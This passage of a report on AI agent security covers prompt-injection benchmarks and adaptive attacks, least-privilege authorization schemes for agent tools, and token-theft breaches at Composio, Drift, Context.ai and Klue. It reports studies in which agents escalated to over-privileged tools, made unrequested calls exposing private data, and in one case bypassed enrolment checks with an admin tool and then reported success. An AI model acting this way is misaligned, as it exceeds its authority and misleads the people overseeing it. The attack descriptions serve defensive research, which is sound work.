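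VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave only one score, for known attacks delivered through connectors. Attacks through connectors are relevant to tool platforms, but a company has had a chance to train its model against known attacks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo for its Llama models.

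Cross, who writes for a small news site, reports that OpenAI scored the newer GPT-6 Sol at 97.13 percent against indirect injection and 99.99 percent against direct attempts to override the model's instructions. Taken at face value, the first score means that almost 3 in 100 indirect attacks got through. That rate isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 0.2 percent, because the two companies used different attacks. The gap between OpenAI's two scores is more informative, since a platform's agents mostly face indirect attacks.

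Other testers get worse results from the same generation of models. PromptArmor built a benchmark from long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. In *FrontierBreach*, the firm claims the highest known success rates against leading models from every provider, including the only successful attacks by any benchmark on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, and Anthropic has an interest in not finding them. But long tasks give an attacker more material in which to hide instructions than short tests do, so some of the difference could well be real.

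### Attackers that adapt

The strongest reason to distrust a low attack success rate is that defences that reported one have later been broken. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the original tests had used fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each one and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. A year later, Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo found the same weakness in filters.

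Training against more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks.

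The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its worst result was 19 hijacked tasks out of 40, against 11 for the other. The researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are far higher than ordinary tasks would give. A difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. The researchers attribute it to automated attackers, which keep rewording a good trick once they find one, so thousands of successful attacks may contain only a few ideas. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor also says how different those attacks were.

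The PIPETTE defence rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Stock attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time, which is the figure a product page would probably cite. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still exploited up to 10 percent of the 40 weak spots.

The Qwen model trained with PIPETTE completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags as suspicious, stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in one test, but the agent then completed only 16.19 percent of its users' tasks. The filter had discarded the data along with the attack.

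### What one success is worth

Success rates also depend on what the attacker asks for. In July 2026, The Next Web reported an experiment in which researchers sent emails to an inbox connected to an agent with a long-term memory. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its memory without telling the user, a far higher rate than in Gray Swan's tests. The agents and attacks were different, but it also seems plausible that models are less likely to treat saving a note as harmful than forwarding confidential prices. A single successful attack then influences later sessions until somebody finds the planted memory.

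The July revision of MCP may also have made successful attacks more valuable to attackers. Servers now give the model identifiers to keep track of things such as a shopping basket. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a hidden instruction could get the agent to reveal one of these identifiers, and whoever has it could take over the basket. This works only if the server doesn't check on each request that the identifier belongs to the user making it.

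The best published rates suggest a low risk for a single company. If five skilled attackers a year each send the sales assistant one email, and each has the 0.2 percent chance of success that Gray Swan measured against Opus 5, the company should expect a successful attack about once in a hundred years. But an attacker who sends that email to 10,000 companies with similar assistants should expect about 20 successes, at almost no cost, and can rewrite the message before the next round. A platform that serves all 10,000 companies could face all 20 successful attacks in a single week.

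## Whether an agent's permissions can be narrowed to its task

When a programmer connects an agent to GitHub's MCP server with a classic access token that has the "repo" scope, the agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the programmer can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. Parkinson and colleagues use this as their main example of excess authority. Invariant Labs exploited this excess with a planted GitHub issue. A token limited to reading that one repository would remove the excess, but it would not be enough if the programmer next asked the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, or to look at a different repository.

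All sides endorse least privilege, but they disagree about whether it can be applied when the task is unknown until the user types it. An administrator can set an ordinary program's permissions once, because its job rarely changes, yet even these permissions are often too broad. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8 percent had more permission than they needed, and another in which cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. Most of this excess does little harm as long as a program repeats the same few operations. But an agent may use any permission it holds if a vague request, a mistake or a planted instruction leads it to do so.

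Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide what to authorize at each tool call, rather than once when the user connects an account. At each call, the system can examine the exact action and its arguments, but OAuth provides very little to compare them with.

### What a scope leaves out

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides an operation into an operator, such as "transfer money", and its operands, such as the recipient and the amount. An ordinary OAuth scope covers only the operator. If a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, her bank can ask her whether the agent may make transfers, but the scope can't specify Bob or the $100. The resulting token would let the agent send $5,000 to somebody else. Similarly, the salesperson wants one change to the Acme deal, but a scope for editing deals covers every deal she can edit.

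Finer scopes help only up to a point. A bank could offer a "transfer up to $500" scope, but it would need another for each range and each recipient. A company with 2,000 deals and ten editable fields per deal would need 20,000 scopes to cover each field of each deal separately, and none of them would specify the new value. Some values aren't known when the user consents. If she asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, the amount depends on the balance Citi returns later.

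Rich Authorization Requests, a newer extension of OAuth, lets an application ask for permission for a specific recipient and amount. Sharma and colleagues object that it requires concrete values in advance. In a task with many steps, the user would have to approve each step as its values became available, and users who face many requests tend to approve nearly all of them.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish authorization from access control. A company's access controls may cap payments at $500, but if the user asked for a $100 payment, the agent isn't authorized to pay $499. Most settings on a tool platform are access controls of this kind.

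### Two smallest permissions at once

Even with well-designed scopes, software that grants the least permission must determine which of two permissions sufficient for a task is smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, October 2026) showed that this question sometimes has no answer.

Google and Microsoft publish tables of the operations that each of their scopes allows. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s allows. Xu counts s as no larger than another scope t when t allows everything that s does:

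$$s \le t \iff M(s) \subseteq M(t).$$

This is a partial order, so it ranks some pairs but not others. An agent can hold several scopes together, so Xu compares combinations of scopes in the same way, by everything each combination allows. A combination is sufficient if it allows every operation in the task. It is minimal if no other sufficient combination allows only some of the operations it allows.

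Suppose the sales assistant only has to read the Acme deal, and the service offers two scopes:

| Scope | Read deals | Change deals | Read invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Edit deals" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Read everything" | Yes | No | Yes |

Both scopes are sufficient, and both are minimal because each allows something the other doesn't. A deceived assistant could alter the deal with "edit deals" or leak the invoices with "read everything". The better choice depends on which the company fears more.

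Real catalogues contain such pairs. To read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use the scope `bigquery`, which allows 286 methods in 10 services, or `cloud-platform.read-only`, which allows 565 methods in 27. Xu counts 144 methods that change something under `bigquery` and 61 under the read-only scope. Some of those 61 are probably harmless reads, because Xu infers changes largely from the type of web request.

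Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in Microsoft's and Google's tables. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks had no single smallest permission, depending on the type of authorization, compared with 3.2 percent for Google. The highest Microsoft figure comes from only 24 tasks, and related tasks often share the same conflict. The 147 affected tasks in the largest Microsoft group involved 51 distinct sets of alternatives. Xu did not observe working agents, so the percentages describe the catalogues rather than how often agents run into the problem.

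When alternative permissions would allow the same task, they can differ greatly in how much else they allow. An agent can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with one minimal permission that reaches 6 operations or another that reaches 265. For managing projects in Google's Firebase, the alternatives range from 248 operations to 12,247. Microsoft assigns almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but it gives level 4 both to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and to an alternative that reaches 11. In the two larger Microsoft groups, 67 and 74 percent of the unrankable pairs had equal levels. Levels were also equal in 61 percent of pairs where one permission plainly allowed more than the other, so much of the problem is that four levels are too few.

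Both scopes in the Acme example are much smaller and safer than full access to the sales database, so none of this justifies the broad "repo" token. But software that computes a single "minimal" permission may be choosing between different risks without the approver knowing. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The company that publishes the scopes can also remove the conflict by adding a scope with only the operations that both permissions share, which is "read deals" in the Acme example. The new scope would be smaller than either and still cover the task.

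### What agents choose when they have a choice

Xu also gave six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger permissions and told them to pick the one that granted the least additional authority. They picked a minimal one in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions, but 18.1 percent of their choices allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models picked the narrowest 54.6 percent of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9 percent when they also saw how many operations each one allowed. A platform could easily add that number to its tool descriptions.

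Those models were explicitly told to minimize their authority, whereas an agent usually has only a task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios, each with six tools, any one of which could do the job. Three tools had low privileges and three had more than the job required. The first time an agent called a low-privilege tool, the tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but it worked on later attempts. The high-privilege tools worked immediately. An agent failed if it used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a low-privilege one to try.

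Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10 percent, with Claude at about 3 percent in the detailed results. Several newer versions of both Claude and GPT have been released since, so the worst figures are a poor guide to the strongest current models. They are more relevant to developers who run small models to save money.

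The errors had more influence than any initial preference for high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 failed 53 times. In 5 cases it went straight to a high-privilege tool, in 13 it first tried one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 it first tried two. Another model was asked to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned a message that it was briefly unavailable and that the agent should retry. The agent instead called an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment checks, then reported success. A sales assistant with an administrator's bulk-editing tool might do the same during a brief Salesforce outage, even with no attacker involved.

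Real tools don't fail on every first attempt, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Even so, a developer can't rely on an agent to leave a powerful tool alone just because a weaker one is available.

General safety training didn't stop agents from choosing tools with more privileges than they needed. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, and it greatly reduced harmful behaviour in two small models. But the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one model, and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. A prompt that told agents to prefer lower-privilege tools, and to retry at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one, helped more, though its effect weakened once tools began to fail.

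Yang and colleagues then trained models to make this choice, first with examples of good decisions and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with modest tools and penalized early escalation. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 percent, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. In both the training scenarios and the test, a modest tool fails once and then works, so part of the improvement may come from learning to retry. A 27 percent failure rate is also far too high for a tool that can delete a database, so developers should remove such tools where they can.

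In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied a milder fault, in which agents read private data that nobody requested. For example, a user asks a banking agent for her balance, and the agent also retrieves her transactions and card details. They wrote 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, and compared the tools each agent called with the smallest set that the user's literal words required. All seven models called too many on average, from 1.18 times the necessary number for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the necessary calls than any other model.

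The wording of the request had the largest effect. Agents made almost no unnecessary tool calls when the request was precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when the same request was vague. To check whether users might want the extra calls, Zhang and colleagues had people judge 340 of them. They considered 71.2 percent unwanted, 17.0 percent neutral and 11.8 percent wanted. Even for vague requests, they wanted only 15.6 percent. If an agent also reads strangers' emails, each unnecessary lookup exposes more private data to a planted instruction.

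Larger selections of tools also led to more extra calls, but the effect levelled off at about 24 tools, and the agents did no worse with 48. That is mildly reassuring for large catalogues, though 48 is still few for a tool platform. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a list of exactly the permitted tools, the extra calls almost disappeared and the agents still made nearly all the necessary ones. When they added unnecessary tools to the list, the agents used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. An approximate list therefore protects much less than an exact one, and a person or a system has to produce the exact list for each request.

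### Computing and filtering the list

A developer can write that list by hand for the sales assistant, but not for a general assistant. The remedies below are meant to narrow an agent's authority while it runs, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

| Remedy | Attacks stopped | Legitimate work blocked | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope computes the smallest set of scopes for a plan | Calls outside those scopes; Xu's account gives no rates | Steps missing from the plan | Approves the set |
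| SelfAudit has the agent drop calls it can't justify | Not tested | Share of necessary tools called falls from 94 to 89 percent | None |
| PAuth compares each call's arguments with the task | Flagged all 634 off-task calls | Questions in 29 of 100 tasks as first worded; none after rewriting | Reviews the task and any call that doesn't match |
| Elastic least privilege lends authority at a rising cost | Forbidden combinations, in theory | Unknown | Decides when the budget runs out |

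MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to compute the minimum permissions an agent needs. As Xu describes it, the system works out which OAuth scopes contain which others across ten applications. It gives each scope a weight, uses integer programming (a standard method for choosing the combination of whole items with the lowest total weight) to find a set that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve it. For the Acme request, the set might allow reading Gmail, editing Salesforce deals and posting to Slack, but not sending mail.

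MiniScope can only choose among existing scopes, and none of them is limited to Acme, so an emailed instruction to change another customer's deal would still work. When a task has two minimal sets of permissions, MiniScope chooses between them by cost. Xu notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique. A user asked to approve one set would have no way of knowing that another existed.

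An agent can also acquire scopes one step at a time, as MCP's guidance recommends. These requests could add up to more authority than the whole task needs, but with Google's scopes, at least, this seems to be rare. Xu tested 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight Google operations. A program that always took the narrowest permission at each step ended up with the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 percent of cases. One that always took the widest minimal permission exceeded that minimum in only 5.5 percent. However, a person may have to approve each new scope, and a planted instruction can create a step that seems to need one.

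Filtering tool calls at each step removes the need for approvals. In SelfAudit, by Zhang and colleagues, the agent lists the calls it plans to make, justifies each one from the user's words, and deletes those it can't justify before running any. On requests that were moderately or very vague, this reduced the number of tools called from 2.28 to 1.68 times the necessary number and cut exposure of private data by 43 percent. Most of the improvement came from the deletion step. When agents only wrote justifications, the ratio rose to 2.42, apparently because they treated having a reason for a call as permission to make it.

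SelfAudit is useful against an overeager agent, but it can't be relied on as a security barrier because a deceived agent would be reviewing its own calls.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters the skills an agent runs rather than the agent's plan. Skills are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. One skill is supposed to chart a user's recent work sessions, but it also sends the report to an outside Telegram account and collects the user's command history. SkillScope generates requests a user might make, removes a suspicious action, and runs the skill again. If the user still gets what they asked for, the action was unnecessary for that request. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for tasks that need it.

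In the tests, the method reduced unnecessary privileged actions by 88.56 percent, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. It depends on the generated requests resembling real ones, but users don't have to answer any questions.

### Making the task the permission

PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose in place of OAuth scopes, is the only one of the four remedies that checks recipients and amounts. The user signs the text of her task, and the agent passes the signed text to each service involved. Each service uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the parts of the program that determine which calls that service should receive, which become the service's rules.

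Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. In simplified form, Chase's rule is:

```text
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, and the agent has to attach this signed value when it calls Chase. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is above $1,000, and calculates a payment of $300. A transfer of $300 to Citi goes through without asking the user. If a planted instruction makes the agent request $301, or send the $300 to John, Chase asks the user to confirm that payment. The agent can't invent a different balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

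To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues adapted AgentDojo's simulated tasks and added some shopping tasks. They then issued 634 calls with a changed amount or recipient, an unrelated tool, or a skipped condition. PAuth caught all of them, and the service asked the user whether to allow each one. An attack could still succeed if the user approved a call without reading the question. But she would see few questions, each with a specific recipient or amount that her task didn't imply. In 44 of the 100 legitimate tasks, the agent had to make three or more calls, which she would otherwise have had to check one by one.

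With PAuth, 71 of the 100 legitimate tasks ran in their original wording without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a value or told the agent to find it in a file or message, and they ran without a question only after the researchers rewrote them. PAuth treats anything that a language model has to extract from a document as unpredictable, so a call that uses it never matches the rule. The agent can read the file first and propose a version of the task with the value filled in, but the user then has to check that version carefully.

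The sales assistant would run into this every day, because a model reads the email to decide whether Acme has accepted the contract, and a model writes the summary for Slack. PAuth would presumably ask the salesperson to approve both the Salesforce update and the Slack post, just as if she had to approve every write. It suits payments and bookings, where the user can state the terms in advance, much better than correspondence.

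PAuth also requires each service to install new software and run a language model. The model cost only 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests, but every service has to pay it separately. Each service receives the full text of the task, so Slack would learn what the salesperson had asked about Acme's contract. For services that don't adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and forwards only calls that match the task. A tool platform already holds the tokens and forwards the calls, so it could add this check without waiting for Salesforce or Slack to adopt PAuth.

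The platform would have to be careful about what the translating model reads. Sharma and colleagues argue that planted instructions can't reach this model because it has no access to outside data. But like CaMeL's privileged model, it receives tool descriptions, in this case from all connected servers. They also expect translation errors to cause unnecessary questions far more often than to let a wrong payment through, because to let one through, an error would have to produce exactly the attacker's recipient and amount. This argument is convincing for accidental errors, but less so if someone writes a tool description to cause an error.

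### A price on extra authority

Parkinson and colleagues observe that the model choosing an agent's next action usually lacks information about how much authority each option requires. In their scheme, elastic least privilege, the agent has a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily get more, within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission draws on a budget that refills over time. The permission expires automatically, and the agent can give it up early to use less of the budget. Similar schemes for people go back to at least 2004, when a report for the US intelligence community proposed giving employees tokens to spend on risky access to documents.

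The price rises as the agent approaches a combination that it must never hold. Parkinson and colleagues use Meta's Rule of Two, which forbids untrusted text, sensitive data and the ability to change or send something in one session. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has, the cost of all borrowed authority is multiplied by

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\varphi}.$$

With one of the three properties, φ is one third and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, and the system refuses the request regardless of the remaining budget. A property counts until the session ends, even if the agent has returned the permission, because text the agent has read stays in its context.

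Parkinson and colleagues work through the example of an agent that fixes a failing build in a public repository. Reading has a basic price of 1 unit a minute and writing a price of 3. The agent already reads untrusted public issues, which multiplies the price by 1.5, so read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a second property, the ability to publish, and raise the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions, it spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240.

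In a second example, a planted issue contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute. The system blocks its attempt to publish because that would complete the forbidden combination. The agent's budget covers eight repositories before it has to ask for more, and the owner then gets a single request for 22 others. The budget soon runs out, and the system revokes access to all eight.

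The budget also sets a limit that holds whatever the model does. If e(t) is the basic price of everything the agent has borrowed at time t, then between times t₀ and t₁

$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1} e(t)\,dt \;\le\; b_0 + r\,(t_1 - t_0) + \Delta,$$

where b₀ is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate and Δ is any extra credit the owner approves. With the example's full budget of 600 units and refill of 5 a minute, the agent can spend at most 900 units in an hour without new credit. That would pay for 15 basic read permissions held for the whole hour, or five at the triple price. But an agent can copy a secret in seconds, so a limit on how long it holds a permission does little to prevent leaks. Parkinson and colleagues say that irreversible actions need an outright ban or separate approval.

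All of this is a proposal, which Parkinson and colleagues illustrated with a short simulation. They chose its numbers to make the system's behaviour visible and ran no experiments with real agents. The limits also depend on every route to an application going through the system and on someone labelling each tool correctly. On a platform with thousands of tools, one tool wrongly labelled "cannot send anything out" could let an agent complete the forbidden combination.

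The sales assistant, whose ordinary job breaks the Rule of Two, would gain little from the elastic part. Reading Gmail immediately raises the multiplier to 3, and the system then refuses the Salesforce update no matter how much budget remains. For such work, Parkinson and colleagues rely instead on owner-approved exceptions or a trusted process that cleans the data for a separate session.

For other work, the proposal depends on whether models use less privilege when they can see its price, since they have no obvious reason to care about a budget. Parkinson and colleagues suggest an experiment on Yang and colleagues' scenarios and on AgentDojo, with four groups of agents. One group would get no information about privilege, one a prompt to prefer less of it, one visible prices, and one visible prices with an enforced budget. If visible prices were enough, developers could adopt them with little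 effort. The prompts that Yang and colleagues tried lost much of their effect once tools began to fail, which suggests that most of any reduction in privilege would have to come from the enforced budget.

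## Whether one store of credentials lowers or concentrates the risk

A limit on an agent's permissions works only if the agent's calls pass through the system that enforces it. Someone who has copied the salesperson's Gmail token can send requests straight to Google, where only the token's scopes still apply. Managed platforms offer to protect such tokens, arguing that a specialist will do it better than a busy developer. A breach at Composio in May 2026 tested that argument.

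### The Composio breach

On 21 May 2026, Composio announced that someone had broken into some of its internal systems. Composio (2026) updated its security bulletin over the following week and described the attack in these steps:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated, and got into an internal agent. This agent monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported connectors that had failed.
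2. Through the agent, the attacker gained elevated access to the automated systems that repair faulty connectors.
3. The attacker then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tools.
4. By chaining these steps, the attacker was eventually able to run any code in that sandbox.

Unlike tool poisoning, which targets a model that reads tool descriptions, this attack targeted the infrastructure that runs the tools. But excess authority seems to have played a part here too. Composio hasn't published its monitoring agent's permissions, though an agent that only has to report failures shouldn't provide a way to add tools.

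Composio's list of leaked connections adds up to 5,042, of which 5,001 were to GitHub. Of the other 41, 12 were to Gmail and one was to Slack, and 19 were Composio's own test accounts. Salesforce isn't on the list. The company says the total is about 0.3 percent of its active connections, which implies roughly 1.7 million active connections (5,042 ÷ 0.003). That is consistent with Composio's *Packaged proof*, a marketing page that claims more than a million connected accounts.

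The 0.3 percent doesn't include what the attacker could have reached with stolen API keys. The attacker probably had access to a cache containing 5,241 API keys, each of which worked for every account in one project. Composio's API could also return the stored tokens if a developer had turned off a masking setting, until Composio removed that option during the incident. A single key might therefore have given access to thousands of accounts. Composio said it didn't know whether the attacker had taken specific keys, and that beyond the listed connections "the impact is not known".

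Accounts differ on how the attacker first got in. Composio says the attacker compromised some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into auxiliary systems by "magic link", an emailed sign-in link that works for anyone who can open the message. It doesn't say where this fits in the sequence above. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) calls one employee's Gmail token the initial point of entry and says it gave the attacker access to the monitoring agent. Composio says the attacker gained that first access by trying many exploits. It also says the attacker used the Gmail route from its staging system, a test version of the service, which suggests that the attacker may already have been inside. Kapoor's firm sells monitoring of OAuth connections, so it has a commercial interest in tracing the breach to a stolen token.

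The breach also affects how far to trust Composio's description of its design. In September, O'Leary wrote that each call runs in a separate container, which would leave an intruder with at most one credential. Composio hasn't explained how someone who could run code in its sandbox obtained thousands, or whether it already used separate containers in May. O'Leary doesn't mention the breach, but some of the safeguards he lists fix weaknesses it exposed. For example, the interface no longer returns tokens, and Composio stores only hashes of its API keys, whereas in May developers could still read a key after creating it.

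### Why revocation was slow and incomplete

Composio couldn't cancel the tokens itself, the way a company can reset its customers' stolen passwords. A stolen token works until it expires or the application that issued it cancels it, so Composio had to ask each application to cancel its own tokens. At first, Composio didn't know how many tokens were at risk.

It immediately revoked the connections it knew had leaked, along with all its users' GitHub tokens as a precaution. Two days later, it told every customer to replace their API keys, and that night it began deleting all keys created before 11 p.m. on 22 May. Products that still used an old key stopped working. By 24 May, it had revoked what it could across about 100 connectors and was advising customers to have their own users revoke the rest.

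Composio says it can't revoke nearly 5 percent of connections, which could be as many as 85,000 if that is a share of all active connections. Google, for instance, refuses to revoke some tokens for apps that a company's administrator has approved, although the tokens still work. Many other connections use an API key that the user copied from a service's settings page. Composio could cancel such keys at only a few services, including Vercel and Cloudflare. It asked more than 50 other companies, such as Notion and HubSpot, to find and cancel exposed credentials.

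The people who could cancel the remaining keys often weren't Composio's customers and may never have heard of it. Hyperagent, an agent product, used Composio to connect its users' accounts. According to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), Composio first told Hyperagent late on 21 May that the breach affected a small number of its customers' GitHub tokens. Two days later, Hyperagent found unusual activity in its Composio account, and Composio warned that other tokens might be exposed. Hyperagent switched off every integration that used Composio, but neither company could cancel the API keys that users had supplied, so those users had to delete the old key at each service and create another.

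Hyperagent also gives a longer period of possible exposure, starting at 06:00 UTC on 21 May, about two hours before the time from which Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity. A user who checked only Composio's shorter period could have missed relevant activity.

When a developer deletes a connection in Composio, the platform stops making calls through it, but a stolen copy of the token can still work at the application. Composio warned its customers about this in May, yet O'Leary writes that the platform asks the application to revoke the token only if the developer's deletion request includes an option that is off by default. If the salesperson leaves her job and the developer deletes her connections without that option, her Gmail token may stay valid.

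### Drift, Context.ai and Klue

The closest comparison to the sales assistant is Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, which also kept tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. An attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens, according to iTnews' *Salesloft hacked via GitHub and AWS in March, Mandiant finds*.

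From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by threat researchers at Google, concluded that the attacker mainly wanted to find more credentials. The attacker searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers had presumably pasted some of these into support cases. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

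At Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, the stolen token belonged to an employee who had signed up for Context.ai's office suite, in which agents could act in a user's other applications. The employee used a Vercel work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings apparently permitted, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel itself wasn't a customer of Context.ai.

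Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to February 2026, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The attacker reached Context.ai's cloud systems, took users' OAuth tokens, and used one to enter a Vercel employee's Google account. From there, the attacker got into Vercel's systems and read environment variables, where developers often keep database passwords and API keys. Vercel let developers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back, but this protection was off by default. Vercel (2026) says the attacker obtained the unprotected variables of a "limited subset" of customers, and that Vercel later found a small number of other compromised accounts. It closed the incident in October without publishing a count.

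Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March and shut down the affected systems, but that didn't revoke any tokens the attacker had copied. It learned only in April, from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken some. Trend Micro also notes that one Vercel customer reported receiving a warning from OpenAI about a leaked key nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, and said the key had existed only in Vercel. The report is unverified, but if it is accurate, somebody had exposed the key in public before Vercel told customers to replace theirs.

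In June 2026, an attacker stole Salesforce tokens from Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors. The attacker used a stolen GitHub credential to add code to Klue's integration service that collected the tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity the next day and alerted Klue, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). The investigators couldn't determine how the attacker got the GitHub credential.

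| Breach | Where the attacker found tokens | What the tokens opened | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | An AI sales agent's cloud systems | Customers' Salesforce records and a few Google accounts | More than 700 organizations potentially affected |
| Context.ai and Vercel, early 2026 | An AI office product's cloud systems | An employee's Google account, then Vercel customers' settings | Potentially hundreds of Context.ai users; no count of Vercel customers |
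| Composio, May 2026 | A tool platform's internal systems | Mostly GitHub accounts; Composio hasn't said what the attacker did with them | 5,042 connections, plus 5,241 exposed API keys |
| Klue, June 2026 | A software company's integration service | Salesforce accounts | No count |

The extents in the last column aren't comparable, because one Drift connection may serve an organization with thousands of users, while a Composio connection may belong to one programmer trying out an agent. The Drift breach probably did more known damage than the Composio breach, because investigators saw the attacker export data from many companies.

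Of these four companies, only Composio sells token storage to other developers. Drift, Context.ai and Klue held tokens for their own users, much as the sales assistant's developer would without a platform. Context.ai used another company's service to carry out actions, but the attacker took the tokens from Context.ai's own systems. Arcade (2026), which sells competing software for connecting agents to applications, calls the problem at Context.ai "token hoarding". The term applies equally to Composio and to a software company that builds its own store.

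### What MCP's rules prevent

The MCP project's changelogs for March 2025, June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 record these main changes to its rules for tokens:

| Version | Authorization rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Servers can ask for more scopes as a task needs them; the project recommends a new way for clients to identify themselves |
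| July 2026 | Clients must check an issuer's name when a response includes it and must keep each issuer's credentials separate; the project begins to retire automatic client registration |

The June 2025 rule protects against a malicious MCP server. Suppose the sales assistant connects to an honest server for Salesforce and a malicious one that offers exchange rates. If the assistant sends the malicious server a token that also works at the Salesforce server, the attacker can use it there. Under the rule, the assistant must name the intended server when it requests a token. The authorization server, which issues tokens after the user signs in, records that name in the token, and each MCP server must reject tokens meant for another. According to the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, tying a token to one server this way works only if the authorization server supports it.

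The issuer check in the July 2026 version addresses a "mix-up" attack, in which a client sends an honest service's sign-in code to the attacker:

1. The assistant starts a sign-in with the attacker's authorization server.
2. The attacker's server redirects the salesperson to an honest service's real sign-in page, where she approves access.
3. The honest service sends the assistant a short code to exchange for a token.
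4. The assistant still believes it is dealing with the attacker's server, so it sends the code there, and the attacker can try to exchange it.

If the response in step 3 names its issuer, the assistant can compare that name with the one it recorded in step 1, see that they differ, and stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project considers this kind of attack more common in MCP because a single client deals with many servers.

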